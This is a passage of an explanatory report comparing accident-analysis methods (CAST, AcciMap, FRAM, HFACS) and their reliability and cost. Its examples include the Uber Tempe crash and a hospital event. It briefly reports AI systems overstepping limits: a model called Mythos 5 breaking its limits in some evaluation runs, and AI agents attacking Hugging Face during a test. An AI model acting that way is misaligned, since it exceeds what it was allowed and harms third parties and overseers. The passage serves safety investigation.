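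Both sets of recommendations have a weakness. Walsh and Schulker recommend a specific technical change but don't say who should make it. The NTSB names the responsible organisations but leaves them to choose the technical changes.

### Why retraining and human review are often weak remedies

The recommendation "Retrain the model" is incomplete unless the analyst specifies what will change. For example, retraining the health-care algorithm on more claims would not have helped while it was still trained to predict cost. Retraining is a reasonable remedy when investigators have evidence of a particular flaw in the target, the data or the reward, and a test that the old model fails. Even then, it doesn't fix the process that led people to approve the model.

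"Add a human in the loop" means having a person review or approve what the software does. Walsh and Schulker warn that this does not eliminate risk, because people may trust an algorithm too much or share its biases. For example, if an algorithm overlooks 200 of 1,000 patients who need extra care, doctors who review everyone it rejects may still miss some of those 200 for either reason.

| How the doctors review | Patients still overlooked |
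|---|---|
| They judge every case independently and recognise 80% of those in need | 40 |
| They are just as skilled, but trust the score and look closely at only a quarter of cases | 160 |
| They share the algorithm's bias and overlook the same patients | 200 |

All three arrangements would look identical in a control diagram. To tell them apart, a hospital could have doctors assess a sample of patients without seeing the scores, then compare their choices with an independent measure of health. If the doctors overlook the same patients as the algorithm, adding their approval won't help. If they choose well without the scores but badly with them, the hospital could hide the scores until the doctors have made a first judgement.

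The Tempe car already had a human in the loop when it crashed, so an analyst who recommends human review should specify what the reviewer will see, how much time they will have, whether they can refuse, and how often they are expected to disagree. A reviewer who never disagrees with the model is more likely to have stopped checking than to have a perfect model.

### When an analyst may stop

CAST has no rule for when an explanation is complete, and an analyst can always ask another question. Some analyses clearly stop too early. The blog Entropic Thoughts describes a software company's report on an outage at a customer's office. The company had switched on two features that did not work together, so it called this combination the root cause and blocked it. Entropic Thoughts criticizes the analysis because it "stopped just as it got interesting". Nobody had asked why it was possible to combine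 the features, or why staff did so without knowing the danger.

It is reasonable to stop going up the control structure when three conditions hold:

- Each unsafe control action has an explanation based on evidence, and not just another label such as "complacency".
- The analyst has answered the questions from earlier steps or marked them as unanswerable.
- Adding another controller would not explain any remaining weakness or change the recommendations.

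These conditions are a practical reading of Leveson's approach, not a formal part of CAST. They require judgement, especially the third, because an analyst can't be sure what an interview would reveal before holding it. An analyst may also stop for lack of money or access if they record the gap, as with GM's part in the Cruise case.

Analysts also need to check whether the same problem exists elsewhere in the organization. After the chemical tank overflow, the investigators recommended a proper filling procedure for that tank but did not mention the plant's other processes. Leveson compares this to playing Whack-a-Mole, removing one symptom at a time. Similarly, someone investigating a hospital algorithm that predicts cost instead of need should check whether the hospital's other models do the same.

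A stopping point can be provisional. In 2019, an analyst of the Tempe crash could have stopped at NHTSA, which could request or require safety assessments. Once NHTSA declined to require them, the analyst had a reason to add Congress, which sets the agency's powers and budget. If a repair is urgent, a team can recommend a temporary measure while it continues to investigate. Palyok lists "We need action taken now" among the reactions that CAST teams have to manage.

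### A checklist for readers

The table lists six common faults in a finished analysis. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015) also lists two of them, stopping at direct causes and following up poorly on recommendations, as symptoms of a failure to learn.

| Fault | Sign | What a sound analysis contains |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst stops at the operator or the model | The last explanation is "distraction" or "bias" | Reasons why others relied on that person or model |
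| There are no controllers above the company | Management is the top box, and every recommendation is internal | Regulators, customers or owners, or a reason for leaving them out |
| The analyst lists failures without reasons | "Failed to" and "did not" appear with nothing about beliefs or pressures | What each controller knew and was trying to do |
| Hindsight shapes the judgement | "Should have", "could have" or "if only" | The evidence that a busy person would have noticed at the time |
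| The analyst asserts what a model believed | "The model thought" rests only on the model's own account | Logs or replays, or an admission that the belief is unknown |
| Recommendations have no owners | "Oversight should be improved" or "consider alternatives" | A responsible role, a deadline and a measure of success |

The NTSB's probable cause statement for the Comair crash at Lexington has two of these signs. It begins with the crew's "failure to use available cues" to identify their position. This describes a lapse without giving a reason, and it relies on hindsight about which cues mattered. The cues were available, but the crew's chart was wrong and they expected some runway lights to be out. Nelson's CAST analysis of the same crash includes these facts in its explanation.

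Walsh and Schulker's analysis does badly on the second and last rows of the checklist. It does better on the first and third, because it looks beyond the model and gives a reason for every controller's behaviour. Some of those reasons lack evidence, such as the claim that the doctors trusted the model. The conclusion about the target is still sound because it rests on Obermeyer and colleagues' experiments, so a reader should not reject a whole analysis for failing part of the checklist.

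A reader can start by searching for suspect phrases, but a better test is to trace one recommendation back through the flaw and the controller's reasons to a document, log or interview. If the only support is an assumption, the recommendation may be fixing a problem that did not exist. Phrase searches are less reliable because "should have" is harmless in a sentence about a duty that someone had accepted before the accident, and an analyst can delete the phrase without changing the reasoning behind it.

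## Choosing between CAST, AcciMap, FRAM and HFACS

Investigators who lack the time or evidence for CAST can use one of the main alternatives, AcciMap, FRAM or HFACS. These methods also cover more than the person or machine closest to the accident, but analysts using them record different things.

### AcciMap: causes on a map of society

AcciMap comes from Jens Rasmussen, who in 1997 described safety as a responsibility shared across six levels. From the top, these are government; regulators and associations; company management and local government; technical and operational managers; work processes and the people who carry them out; and equipment and surroundings. The analyst draws a row for each level, writes each failure, decision or action in a box on its row, and adds arrows to show what influenced what.

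Stanton compared eight methods on the Uber crash in Tempe. He began his AcciMap with an Actor Map, which sorts the people, organisations and objects that might have played a part by system level. The analyst then asks what each one contributed. Stanton added two levels at the top for national committees and international bodies. He identified 19 actors and 39 decisions, actions and events, from which he drew 21 possible recommendations.

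An arrow in an AcciMap can stand for any kind of influence, whereas a CAST analyst has to decide whether each arrow is a control action or feedback. This takes longer but makes missing feedback easier to notice. AcciMap also has no entry for a process model. Stanton acknowledges that AcciMap highlights decisions more than the reasons for them. An analyst can add the reasons, but the method doesn't prompt for them.

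### FRAM: how ordinary variations combine

The psychologist Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). People constantly adjust their work to fit the time, information and resources they have. In a presentation on FRAM, Hollnagel (2012) argued that these approximate adjustments are why things go right and also why they sometimes go wrong. A FRAM analyst therefore starts by studying how normal work varies rather than by looking for a failure.

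*What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) describes four steps in FRAM. The analyst lists the functions that people, machines and organisations carry out, describes how each one varies, links them to see how the variations combine, and looks for ways to monitor or reduce unwanted variation. Each function has six aspects, which the table illustrates with the Uber software's function of warning its operator. This example is not from a published FRAM analysis.

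| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it works on | A predicted collision |
| Output | What it produces | An alarm |
| Precondition | What must be true first | The software is driving |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | The car's computer |
| Time | How timing affects it | The seconds left before impact |
| Control | What regulates it | The rule that delayed a response for one second |

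The output of one function can become any of the other five aspects of another function. Here, the alarm is an input to the operator's function of taking over the car. On earlier trips, the software may often have relabelled an object, and operators may often have looked down, without causing harm. In Tempe, the two happened together, and the alarm came too late to be useful. Hollnagel calls such a combination *functional resonance*, by analogy with vibrations that reinforce one another.

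FRAM has no levels of authority. An analyst can include a regulator's work as a function, but the method does not prompt for it. Stanton lists the absence of government and regulators as a limitation.

### HFACS: sorting failings into categories

HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, is a list of categories that Shappell and Wiegmann published for aviation in 2001. It builds on psychologist James Reason's *Swiss cheese model*, in which an organisation's defences are like slices of cheese with holes in them, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are unsafe acts by front-line staff, and others are latent conditions, such as poor training, that may have existed for years.

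HFACS has four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. The first version divided these into 17 categories, and a later one has 19. The analyst reads the accident report and assigns each failing to a category, such as "perceptual errors" or "inadequate supervision". Using the same categories for every accident lets analysts count failings across hundreds of accidents. But they can easily miss a failing that isn't on the list. The original list also has no level above the organisation, although some later analysts have added one for government.

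HFACS also lacks categories for AI failures. Stanton's HFACS analysis puts the Uber software's misclassification of Elaine Herzberg under "technological environment", a precondition for a person's unsafe act. This treats the software as part of the surroundings, although it was driving the car. An analyst who wanted to count AI failures would have to add categories for them. Other industries have made similar changes. Railway investigators, for example, have their own version of HFACS.

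### What each method records about the disabled braking

Uber's decision to disable Volvo's emergency braking illustrates how the methods differ in practice. The table shows how Stanton recorded the decision in four of his published analyses and what each method would lead an analyst to ask next.

| Method | Stanton's entry | Next question |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Boxes for the decision to disable Volvo's system and for brakes that could not respond | What influenced this decision, and what did it affect? |
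| FRAM | "Control vehicle" is one of seven functions, out of 13, that did not work as expected | What else varied at the same time? |
| HFACS | "Disabling of Volvo City Safety", under technological environment | Which failings in supervision and organisation go with it? |
| CAST | An unidentified hazard at Uber, a missing control action in the car, and Volvo's failure to prevent the change | Why did the engineers think testing was safe without it? |

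The HFACS entry loses the most information because it records an engineering decision as a condition of the car. The AcciMap keeps the decision and its place in the company. The CAST entry also shows that Volvo could have acted. But Stanton's short CAST analysis does not answer the question in the last column, so it improves on the AcciMap less than a full analysis would.

FRAM is poorly suited to this fact because it analyzes variability, and Volvo's braking was always off when Uber's software was driving. A FRAM analyst would learn more from the operator's attention, which did vary and was supposed to make up for the disabled braking.

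None of the eight analyses identified that Uber's own software suppressed braking, which the NTSB described in its final report. A full CAST analysis might have raised this possibility earlier, because the analyst has to describe what each controller, including Uber's software, does in an emergency. This is a reason to expect CAST to help, but not evidence that it does, since Stanton's CAST analysis contained the same mistake as the others.

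### Stanton's ratings

Stanton carried out the comparison for a British project, with £480,000 of government funding, on better ways to investigate road crashes. He rated the methods with two other human factors researchers, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker. They also included four methods besides those in the table above:

- **Fault tree analysis** traces the combinations of events that could produce an accident.
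- **Bow-tie** sets out threats and defences on one side of a hazardous event and its consequences on the other.
- **STEP** puts each participant's actions on a timeline.
- **EAST-BL** maps networks of tasks, people and information to find where they break down.

The table gives the main results for CAST and its three closest rivals.

| Criterion | AcciMap | FRAM | HFACS | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
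| System levels covered, out of six | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Tenets of accident causation met, out of seven | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Complexity | Low | High | Low | High |
| Time needed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Ease of use | High | Low | High | Low |
| Training needed | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Reliance on subject experts | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Suitability for road crashes | High | Low | Medium | High |
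| Evidence of practical impact | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Only AcciMap and CAST covered every level. AcciMap also met six of the seven tenets, which are principles such as "multiple actors contribute" and "feedback between levels is poor or absent". The exception was the gradual migration from safe to unsafe behaviour, which a static diagram can't show. Stanton recommended AcciMap for the project.

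The recommendation suits the project's purpose. About 1,700 people die on British roads each year, and a small investigation unit needs a method that staff can learn quickly. The ratings are weaker evidence that AcciMap explains accidents better.

The criteria favour AcciMap, because both the levels and the tenets come from Rasmussen's work, on which AcciMap is also based. Stanton remarks that AcciMap's good score on the tenets is perhaps no surprise. A gap of one tenet between AcciMap and CAST therefore means little. The practical ratings are more convincing, because the differences are larger and have an obvious explanation, which is that drawing boxes and arrows takes less work than reconstructing what each controller believed.

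These ratings are still the opinions of the three researchers, who did not time newcomers using each method or check which analysis led to better recommendations. They rated AcciMap "medium" for evidence of both reliability and validity, but gave CAST and FRAM no rating on either. All four methods scored the same on practical impact, lower than fault trees and bow-ties.

Experts may prefer methods they know well, but there is little sign that Stanton favoured his own. He helped to create EAST-BL, which the group rated as having low practical impact and requiring a lot of training.

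The comparison also used a single crash, which the researchers analysed from early information. Stanton argued that new facts were unlikely to change the comparison, which is reasonable for ratings of complexity or training. But a good method should also help investigators notice what they don't yet know, and a comparison completed before the final report can't test this.

The peer-reviewed version, published in *Safety Science* later in 2019, reached the same conclusion. In it, Stanton and his co-authors wrote that earlier comparisons in outdoor education, defence and rail had also favoured AcciMap. This is some support, but those comparisons typically covered only two or three methods. They are also less independent than they look, because Salmon led the outdoor education study and Stanton led the defence one.

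Both versions identified AcciMap's lack of set categories as a weakness, because different analysts may describe the same factor differently. *Road Collision Investigation Project* (Stanton, 2022) has since listed and defined AcciMap factors, and used the list to count how often they appeared. An investigation unit can now combine AcciMap's wide coverage with some of the consistency of HFACS.

### How often researchers have used each method

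Hulme and colleagues searched four databases for accident analyses published between January 1990 and July 2018. They found 73 studies, of which 43 used HFACS, 20 used AcciMap, six used STAMP or CAST and four used FRAM. Aviation, shipping, rail, public health and mining were the most common subjects.

These numbers probably understate the use of CAST. The review covered only peer-reviewed journal articles in English, which excludes the theses, conference presentations and company reports where several of the CAST analyses discussed in earlier sections appeared. The search terms also included STAMP's full name but not CAST's. HFACS would probably still have ranked first in a broader search, since it is older than CAST and takes less time to apply. An investigator who chooses HFACS will find far more published examples to compare with.

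A method's popularity does not show that it finds the right causes. The studies also identified more contributory factors at the lower levels, among equipment, staff and operations, than at the higher ones. Choosing a method that includes government therefore does not ensure that an analyst will find factors at that level. Limited evidence may be part of the reason. Stanton points out that data on road crashes come mostly from the bottom two levels of an AcciMap. An analyst who relies on a police report will lack evidence about the higher levels with any of the four methods.

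### Leveson's case against the Swiss cheese model

Leveson has criticised the ideas behind two of the rival methods. In *Safety III* (2020), she argues that the Swiss cheese model is an ordinary chain of events drawn differently. She considers it even narrower than a general event chain because it concentrates on human error and seems to leave out design errors. If an aircraft's wings fell off, she writes, the model would still assign major responsibility to the pilot's actions.

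The sociologist Andrew Hopkins defends Reason's model in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), replying mainly to similar criticisms in Leveson's 2011 book. He argues that each hole in the Swiss cheese model is necessary for the accident but, unlike a falling domino, is not sufficient to cause the next failure. If the first defence fails, the second will normally stop the accident.

Three independent defences that each fail once in 100 times will all fail together once in a million times, but if a budget cut weakens them so that each fails once in five times, they will all fail together once in 125 times. Hopkins argues that major accidents happen because defences that should have been in place were not, and that asking why they were missing leads investigators to the organisation. Reason's fuller 1997 diagram traces unsafe acts back to workplace and organisational conditions. It also allows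 for accidents without any front-line error, such as the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia.

Hopkins has the better argument on these points. Leveson's description doesn't fit Reason's 1997 model, which includes organisational causes and conditions that existed long before the accident. Hopkins calls Leveson's approach "very similar to Reason's".

Part of her objection still holds, however. In the English chemical reactor, every defence met its specification, but the design lacked a rule linking two valves that each worked. An analyst could call the missing rule a hole, but only after finding it some other way. A CAST analyst is more likely to find it, because they ask which constraint the design should have enforced. Hopkins also defends Reason's model, not HFACS. Even if the model is sound, an HFACS analyst has to fit an accident into a fixed list of categories.

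### Leveson's case against FRAM

Leveson objects to FRAM mainly because it describes a system without analysing it. She compares its diagrams to SADT, a 1960s technique for mapping business processes, and doubts that anyone could use them for something as complex as an aircraft. Her own group specified an aircraft collision-avoidance system with at least 10⁴⁰ possible states. They could analyse that specification because it had a mathematical foundation, which she does not see in FRAM.

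She also rejects the idea that success and failure have the same source. A car's brakes normally work because their performance does not vary from the design, and a leak of brake fluid is not an approximate adjustment. She complains that Hollnagel's books contain no worked example of a real accident.

Hollnagel and Leveson also disagree about his description of FRAM as a "method sine model", or method without a model. Hollnagel explained in a 2012 presentation that the analyst first builds a model of how the particular system functions, rather than fitting events to an existing model. Leveson objected eight years later that every analysis depends on assumptions about how accidents happen, and that FRAM's own principles are such assumptions. She is right that FRAM has assumptions, but an analyst can accept them and still avoid starting with a ready-made model of the accident.

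Some of her other criticisms go too far. She relied mainly on two of Hollnagel's books, from 2014 and 2018, and not on his 2012 book about FRAM. By the time she wrote, other researchers had published accident analyses using the method, including the four that Hulme and colleagues found, though four studies are a small basis for trusting a method. In Hulme and colleagues' account, FRAM's last two steps are to combine the variations and look for ways to reduce them, which goes beyond description.

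The objection about brakes is stronger, because variation explains human work better than it explains a part that breaks or a rule that never changes, such as Robodebt's averaging formula. But many AI systems vary. Mythos 5 broke its limits in only some runs of the same evaluation, so a FRAM analyst could reasonably ask what usually kept such behaviour from causing harm.

### Matching the method to the investigation

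The choice depends on what the investigator needs to produce and on the time and evidence available. The suggestions below are based on how the methods work and on Stanton's ratings, because his comparison did not test which method prevents more accidents.

| Purpose | Method | Time and evidence | Main weakness for AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count recurring problems across many incidents | HFACS, with added categories | Little time per case; short reports are enough | Treats the AI as part of the surroundings |
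| Show quickly how companies and governments contributed | AcciMap | Little time; public documents are enough for a first version | Does not prompt for what people or software believed |
| Understand work that usually goes well, such as doctors handling alerts | FRAM | A lot of time; interviews and observation of normal work | Does not prompt for regulators or unclear authority |
| Explain why controls failed and redesign them | CAST | A lot of time; logs, interviews and design documents | Awkward when nobody has clear authority |

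The last weakness matters for groups of AI agents. Stanton notes that CAST assumes a hierarchy, although relationships between organisations are not always hierarchical. This is why the analysis needed a second control diagram for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. FRAM does not assume a hierarchy, so it might describe the agents' shared work more easily, but it would be less useful for finding out who at OpenAI could have stopped the test.

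Limited evidence can matter more than limited time when choosing a method. An outsider with only news reports about a chatbot could fill in every box of a CAST analysis, but many entries about what people believed would be guesses. An AcciMap of the decisions on record would rely less on guesswork. If logs and witnesses become available later, the analyst can keep the map and use CAST on the controllers whose behaviour still needs explaining. Combining methods is normal, and most of the studies that Hulme and colleagues reviewed added another technique to the basic method.

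A company with hundreds of minor AI incidents a year could sort all of them into categories and choose a few for CAST. Sorting would show, for example, that staff often override a particular safeguard. A CAST analysis of one such case could explain why overriding it seemed reasonable to them.

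## How far analysts agree, what CAST costs and who uses it

Stanton's comparison did not rate CAST's reliability. A method is reliable if different analysts reach similar findings about the same accident, and if one analyst reaches similar findings when repeating the analysis. One group of researchers checked this by comparing existing analyses, and another ran an experiment.

### Agreement on a ferry accident

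*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four analyses of the Sewol ferry accident in South Korea. The two STAMP analyses shared 65% of their causal factors, and the two AcciMap analyses shared 38%. The overlap between a STAMP analysis and an AcciMap analysis was as low as 8%, so analysts who chose different methods could list almost entirely different causal factors.

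These percentages are approximate, because someone has to decide whether "poor training" in one analysis is the same factor as "inexperienced crew" in another. In an earlier version of the comparison, Filho, Jun and Waterson (2017) reported overlaps of 61% and 31%. The percentages also depend on how overlap is calculated. If two analysts each list 20 factors and share 13, they agree on 65% of each list but only 48% of the 27 different factors.

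Each method was used in only two analyses, so the higher agreement between the STAMP analyses could also come from two analysts who think alike. The earlier version concluded that each study's recommendations reflected the analyst's focus and knowledge.

### An experiment on the Tempe crash

In a larger test, reported in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), researchers gave people who worked in safety or human factors six hours of training in CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet, a newer method based on a network of tasks. The participants practised on a ferry disaster, then spent an hour per method analysing Uber's crash in Tempe under exam conditions. Thirty people did this twice, four weeks apart.

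For CAST, each participant received a list of 17 contributory factors and a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback links. They matched each factor to a link and then classified it as a type of control or feedback failure.

To score agreement, the researchers compared two sets of answers and counted four things:

- **Hits (H):** answers that both analysts chose
- **False alarms (FA):** answers that only the first analyst chose
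- **Misses (M):** answers that only the second analyst chose
- **Correct rejections (CR):** answers that neither chose

They combined these counts in two main measures:

hit rate = H / (H + M)

correlation = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

Suppose two analysts attach 10 of the 17 factors to the same links. Each of the other seven factors produces one false alarm and one miss. Of the 17 × 14 = 238 possible pairings of a factor with a link, the remaining 214 are correct rejections. The hit rate is 10/17, or 59%. The correlation is (10 × 214 − 7 × 7) / (17 × 221) = 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

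The table combines the results for both parts of each task. The figures for repeated analyses are averages across all 30 participants, and the figures for different analysts are medians from comparing ten experienced participants with one another.

| Measure | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, same analyst after four weeks | 56% | 54% | 55% |
| Hit rate, different analysts | 42% | 57% | 42% |
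| Correlation, same analyst after four weeks | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Correlation, different analysts | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

Analysts agreed with each other significantly more when they used CAST than when they used the other methods, but no method reached the 80% hit rate that the researchers considered acceptable. When analysts classified CAST factors a second time, their hit rate against their own earlier answers was only 43%.

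The research programme that found CAST ahead included Paul Salmon, who helped to develop AcciNet, so the result did not come from CAST's own supporters. But CAST participants had an easier task, because they started with a finished diagram, while AcciMap participants had to place 37 factors and draw the arrows between them. The researchers suggest that the diagram may explain CAST's better score, and expect that agreement would have been lower if participants had drawn their own.

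The experiment also left out the most important part of a CAST analysis, explaining each controller's behaviour. It measured how consistently people sort known facts, so it provides little evidence of how consistently they investigate.

In an earlier experiment in the same programme, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*) tested accuracy by comparing participants' answers with an expert analysis. They found the results unsatisfactory for all three methods. The expert analysis is also an opinion, so a low score shows that trained newcomers differ from experts, not necessarily that the newcomers are wrong.

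### Does disagreement matter if the aim is to learn?

Some disagreements are harmless. One analyst of the Tempe crash might classify Uber's failure to watch its camera recordings as missing feedback to managers, and another as missing control over operators, but both would recommend that somebody watch the recordings. If two analysts find different but real weaknesses, the organisation can fix both.

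Disagreement between analysts matters because some findings are false. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* argues that pooling unreliable analyses collects more false findings along with the true ones. Acting on a false finding costs money and can introduce a new hazard. Disagreement also matters when a company counts findings across many incidents, because an apparent rise in "missing feedback" could be due only to a new analyst joining the team.

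Comparing two independent analyses can also help estimate how many weaknesses both analysts missed. Suppose each finds 12 weaknesses and eight are on both lists. The second analyst found two-thirds of the first one's list. If that analyst also found two-thirds of all the weaknesses, there are 18 in total. The two have found 16 between them, so about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because a weakness that is hard for one analyst to find is usually hard for the other.

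A second analyst will probably help most with the upper levels of the control structure. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* describes a 2022 health-care study in which three teams used AcciMap on the same case. The teams identified front-line factors more consistently than organisational ones, and drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links.

### What CAST added to a hospital's own investigation

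The most detailed figures on what CAST finds and costs come from a CAST analysis of a hospital event that did not involve AI. *Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) of an Adverse Event* (Harrington, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) examines how five clinicians at an American medical centre overlooked a breast cancer patient's very low level of the hormone cortisol. An outside cardiologist noticed it ten days after the test, and the patient recovered.

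The hospital had already carried out a root cause analysis, the standard method in health care, and concluded that a member of the presurgical testing staff had read the results too quickly. It reminded these staff to read results carefully and set its software to flag cortisol values outside the normal morning range of 5 to 25 micrograms per decilitre.

The CAST team asked why the result had looked normal. The software showed abnormal results in red and normal ones in black, but it also used black for results it had not checked, including cortisol. The normal range was in a hidden note marked by an asterisk, and most clinicians did not know what the asterisk meant. Presurgical staff saw patients in back-to-back 30-minute appointments with no time set aside for reading results.

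The team also found that the hospital's fix flags some afternoon results incorrectly, and this patient's appointment was at 1:30 p.m. The normal afternoon range is 3 to 12, but a result of 15 gets no flag and a result of 4 does.

The strongest evidence that the analysis found a real weakness is that flags were effectively disabled for 15% of common laboratory tests, a figure the hospital could check. *Applying CAST to a Healthcare Adverse Event* (Thomas, Harrington and Leveson, 2026) reports that a software script revealed this. Most of the people the team had asked beforehand had no idea how many of these tests lacked working flags, and one person said that 99.9% had them. Reminding one group of staff to be careful would not have uncovered the problem.

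The CAST report added dozens of recommendations for the laboratory, managers, doctors and regulators. The number of recommendations is a weak measure of success because it doesn't show whether patients became safer.

### The cost, and who made the comparison

Thomas and colleagues estimate that the CAST analysis took about 20 one-hour interviews and ten hours of analysis, not counting the time to write the full report and have stakeholders review it. If each interview involved one investigator and one interviewee, the total was about 50 person-hours. That is within the 20 to 90 person-hours that an ordinary root cause analysis in health care takes, according to American Nurse.

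Other teams might need longer, because this one included Leveson and Thomas, who helped develop the methods, and had already studied the American laboratory-data system using STPA. That study involved interviews with fifty people, according to a list of STAMP research kept by MIT. But the team were outsiders who had to learn how the hospital worked, and they expect that hospital staff would need much less time.

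The CAST team itself made the comparison with the hospital's investigation, under a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The team also knew the hospital's conclusions before starting its own analysis. A second investigation by any method might have found more than the first.

O'Neil's thesis, *Application of CAST to hospital adverse events* (2014), partly avoids this problem. O'Neil took a fictionalised accident that the US Department of Veterans Affairs had written to teach root cause analysis, and compared a CAST analysis of it with the department's own. CAST identified a broader set of causes, and extra interviews are unlikely to explain the difference because both analyses concerned a written case. But Leveson supervised the thesis. She also co-wrote *A Systems Approach to Analyzing and Preventing Hospital Adverse Events*, a comparison on heart-surgery cases that aimed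 to show CAST was a more powerful alternative.

All three comparisons therefore involved CAST's creator. In a fairer test, two teams would investigate the same accident for the same number of hours, each using a different method, and outsiders would judge the findings without knowing which method produced them.

### Using language models to help

Analysts could save time by having a language model draft parts of the work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes common faults in tools that do this for STPA. A model may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist or write a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". The tool may also not record which prompt led to which finding.

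Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to this kind of tool, an approach they call Meta-STPA, and built a tool with safeguards against the hazards they found:

- For each control action, the software creates four blanks, one for each form of unsafe control action. The model must fill every blank or explain why it doesn't apply, so a structure with 30 control actions produces 120 entries.
- Eight automatic checks look for faults such as vague wording, unverified standards and missing links between entries.
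- The tool blocks a PDF or emailed report that contains errors unless an engineer writes a justification.
- A log identifies the model, its settings, and each prompt and reply.

In 20 tests designed to provoke bad output, the tool's written principles raised its average safety score by about 80%. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not have this effect. The choice of models also mattered when the tool analysed its own design. A strong pair arrived at all eight principles for governing such a tool, while a weaker pair arrived at three.

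Most of these checks test the form of an analysis, not whether it is correct. The model still draws the control structure, so if it leaves out a regulator, the software creates no blanks for that regulator and the list looks complete. Comparing several models helps only if their answers are matched by meaning. An early version of the tool reported 100% disagreement because models had given the same controllers different names. Agreement between models is also weak evidence, since they may make the same mistakes.

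Tetteh and colleagues tested STPA rather than CAST, and CAST requires more than a plausible scenario. In the hospital case, the team could not interview the surgeon, so they could only write what the surgeon "may have believed" and note that the information was missing. A language model could easily invent a convincing account instead.

Every entry about a person's beliefs should therefore cite a passage in an interview, log or document, and a human analyst should read it. Models are safer for sorting transcripts or suggesting interview questions, because investigators can discard a bad question without affecting the findings. If the model helping with the investigation was also involved in the incident, as in METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, investigators should check a sample of its work by hand.

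### Who uses CAST

Google is the best-documented user among technology companies. Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss explain in an article for USENIX, a computing association, that Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, have adopted STAMP, CAST and STPA. Barroso (2026), in *The Case of the Misnamed Cities*, reports that Google has used CAST on major incidents for three years. In one of them, Google Maps showed users incorrect data. The original review focused on the immediate chain of events, and the CAST analysis found systemic factors behind it.

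Google also trains its own staff in STPA. One teacher of the *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) has spent five years applying STPA and CAST to dozens of Google's critical systems. These accounts come from people who use and teach the methods, so they are good evidence that Google uses CAST but weaker evidence that CAST prevents more outages than ordinary reviews do.

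Outside computing, MIT's list includes recent CAST analyses of suicide and substance abuse among US Navy sailors at a shipyard, and of a hypothetical helicopter accident based on a real incident. Walsh and Schulker's study of the health-care algorithm remains a rare CAST analysis of an AI system.

### Barriers in AI organisations

Fast releases leave little time for investigation. Kroll and colleagues say that constant rush work and a culture of "no bad news" are widespread in information technology, and that organisations often see safety work as a cost and a source of delay. Ten hours of analysis would delay few releases, but the interviews would take time from engineers already working on the next one.

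The evidence on secrecy and litigation is less direct. Harrington and colleagues did not name the medical centre, which is one way to avoid embarrassing an organisation when publishing an analysis. Anonymity would work less well for AI companies, because there are few of them and their serious incidents are often in the news. A CAST report also records what people knew and when, which could help someone suing the company. The threat of a court-martial affected testimony about the helicopters shot down over Iraq, and a company's lawyers might similarly advise staff not to speak freely.

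Few AI companies are known to have a control structure diagram ready before an incident. The hospital case suggests that investigators can build one afterwards, though this takes time, since the team there built its diagram mostly from interviews. An existing STPA diagram would save some of that time.

Limited authority is harder to overcome. The hospital's quality assurance group declined to investigate the doctors' role because none appeared to have been involved, although the surgeon and the oncologist had both received the results. The CAST team did interview regulators, who gave conflicting answers. One inspector said the rules required a flag for a test like cortisol, and another said a note was enough. An AI company's own safety team can't require a regulator to answer questions, and may not be able to question the company's chief executive. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior roles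 for safety staff, which would help them question executives but not regulators.

Trained analysts are also scarce. Only two of the 30 safety and human factors professionals in the reliability experiment rated their expertise in CAST as medium or high before the training. The participants were volunteers attending workshops in Australia, so the proportion could differ elsewhere, but it is unlikely to be higher among an AI company's staff than among safety professionals.

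### Mistaking an analysis for proof of safety

A company that overcomes these barriers can still draw the wrong conclusion from its analysis. Kroll and colleagues warn that risk management can become an end in itself, with staff following procedures that no longer reduce risk. A detailed STAMP diagram can then give false confidence.

One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX 8. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was acceptable because it had worked well in a military tanker. But the airliner's version differed from the tanker's in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed.

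A CAST analysis can mislead in a similar way, because it explains one loss in terms of the control structure that existed at the time. If the company has since retrained its model or given its agents new permissions, the analysis describes an older system. A weakness may also be missing from the report because the analyst overlooked it. In the reliability experiments, analysts often disagreed even when they had the same diagram and list of factors.

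A regulator who receives a CAST report should therefore ask for evidence that the changes worked. At the hospital, for example, someone could rerun the script a year later to check whether 15% of common tests still lack working flags.
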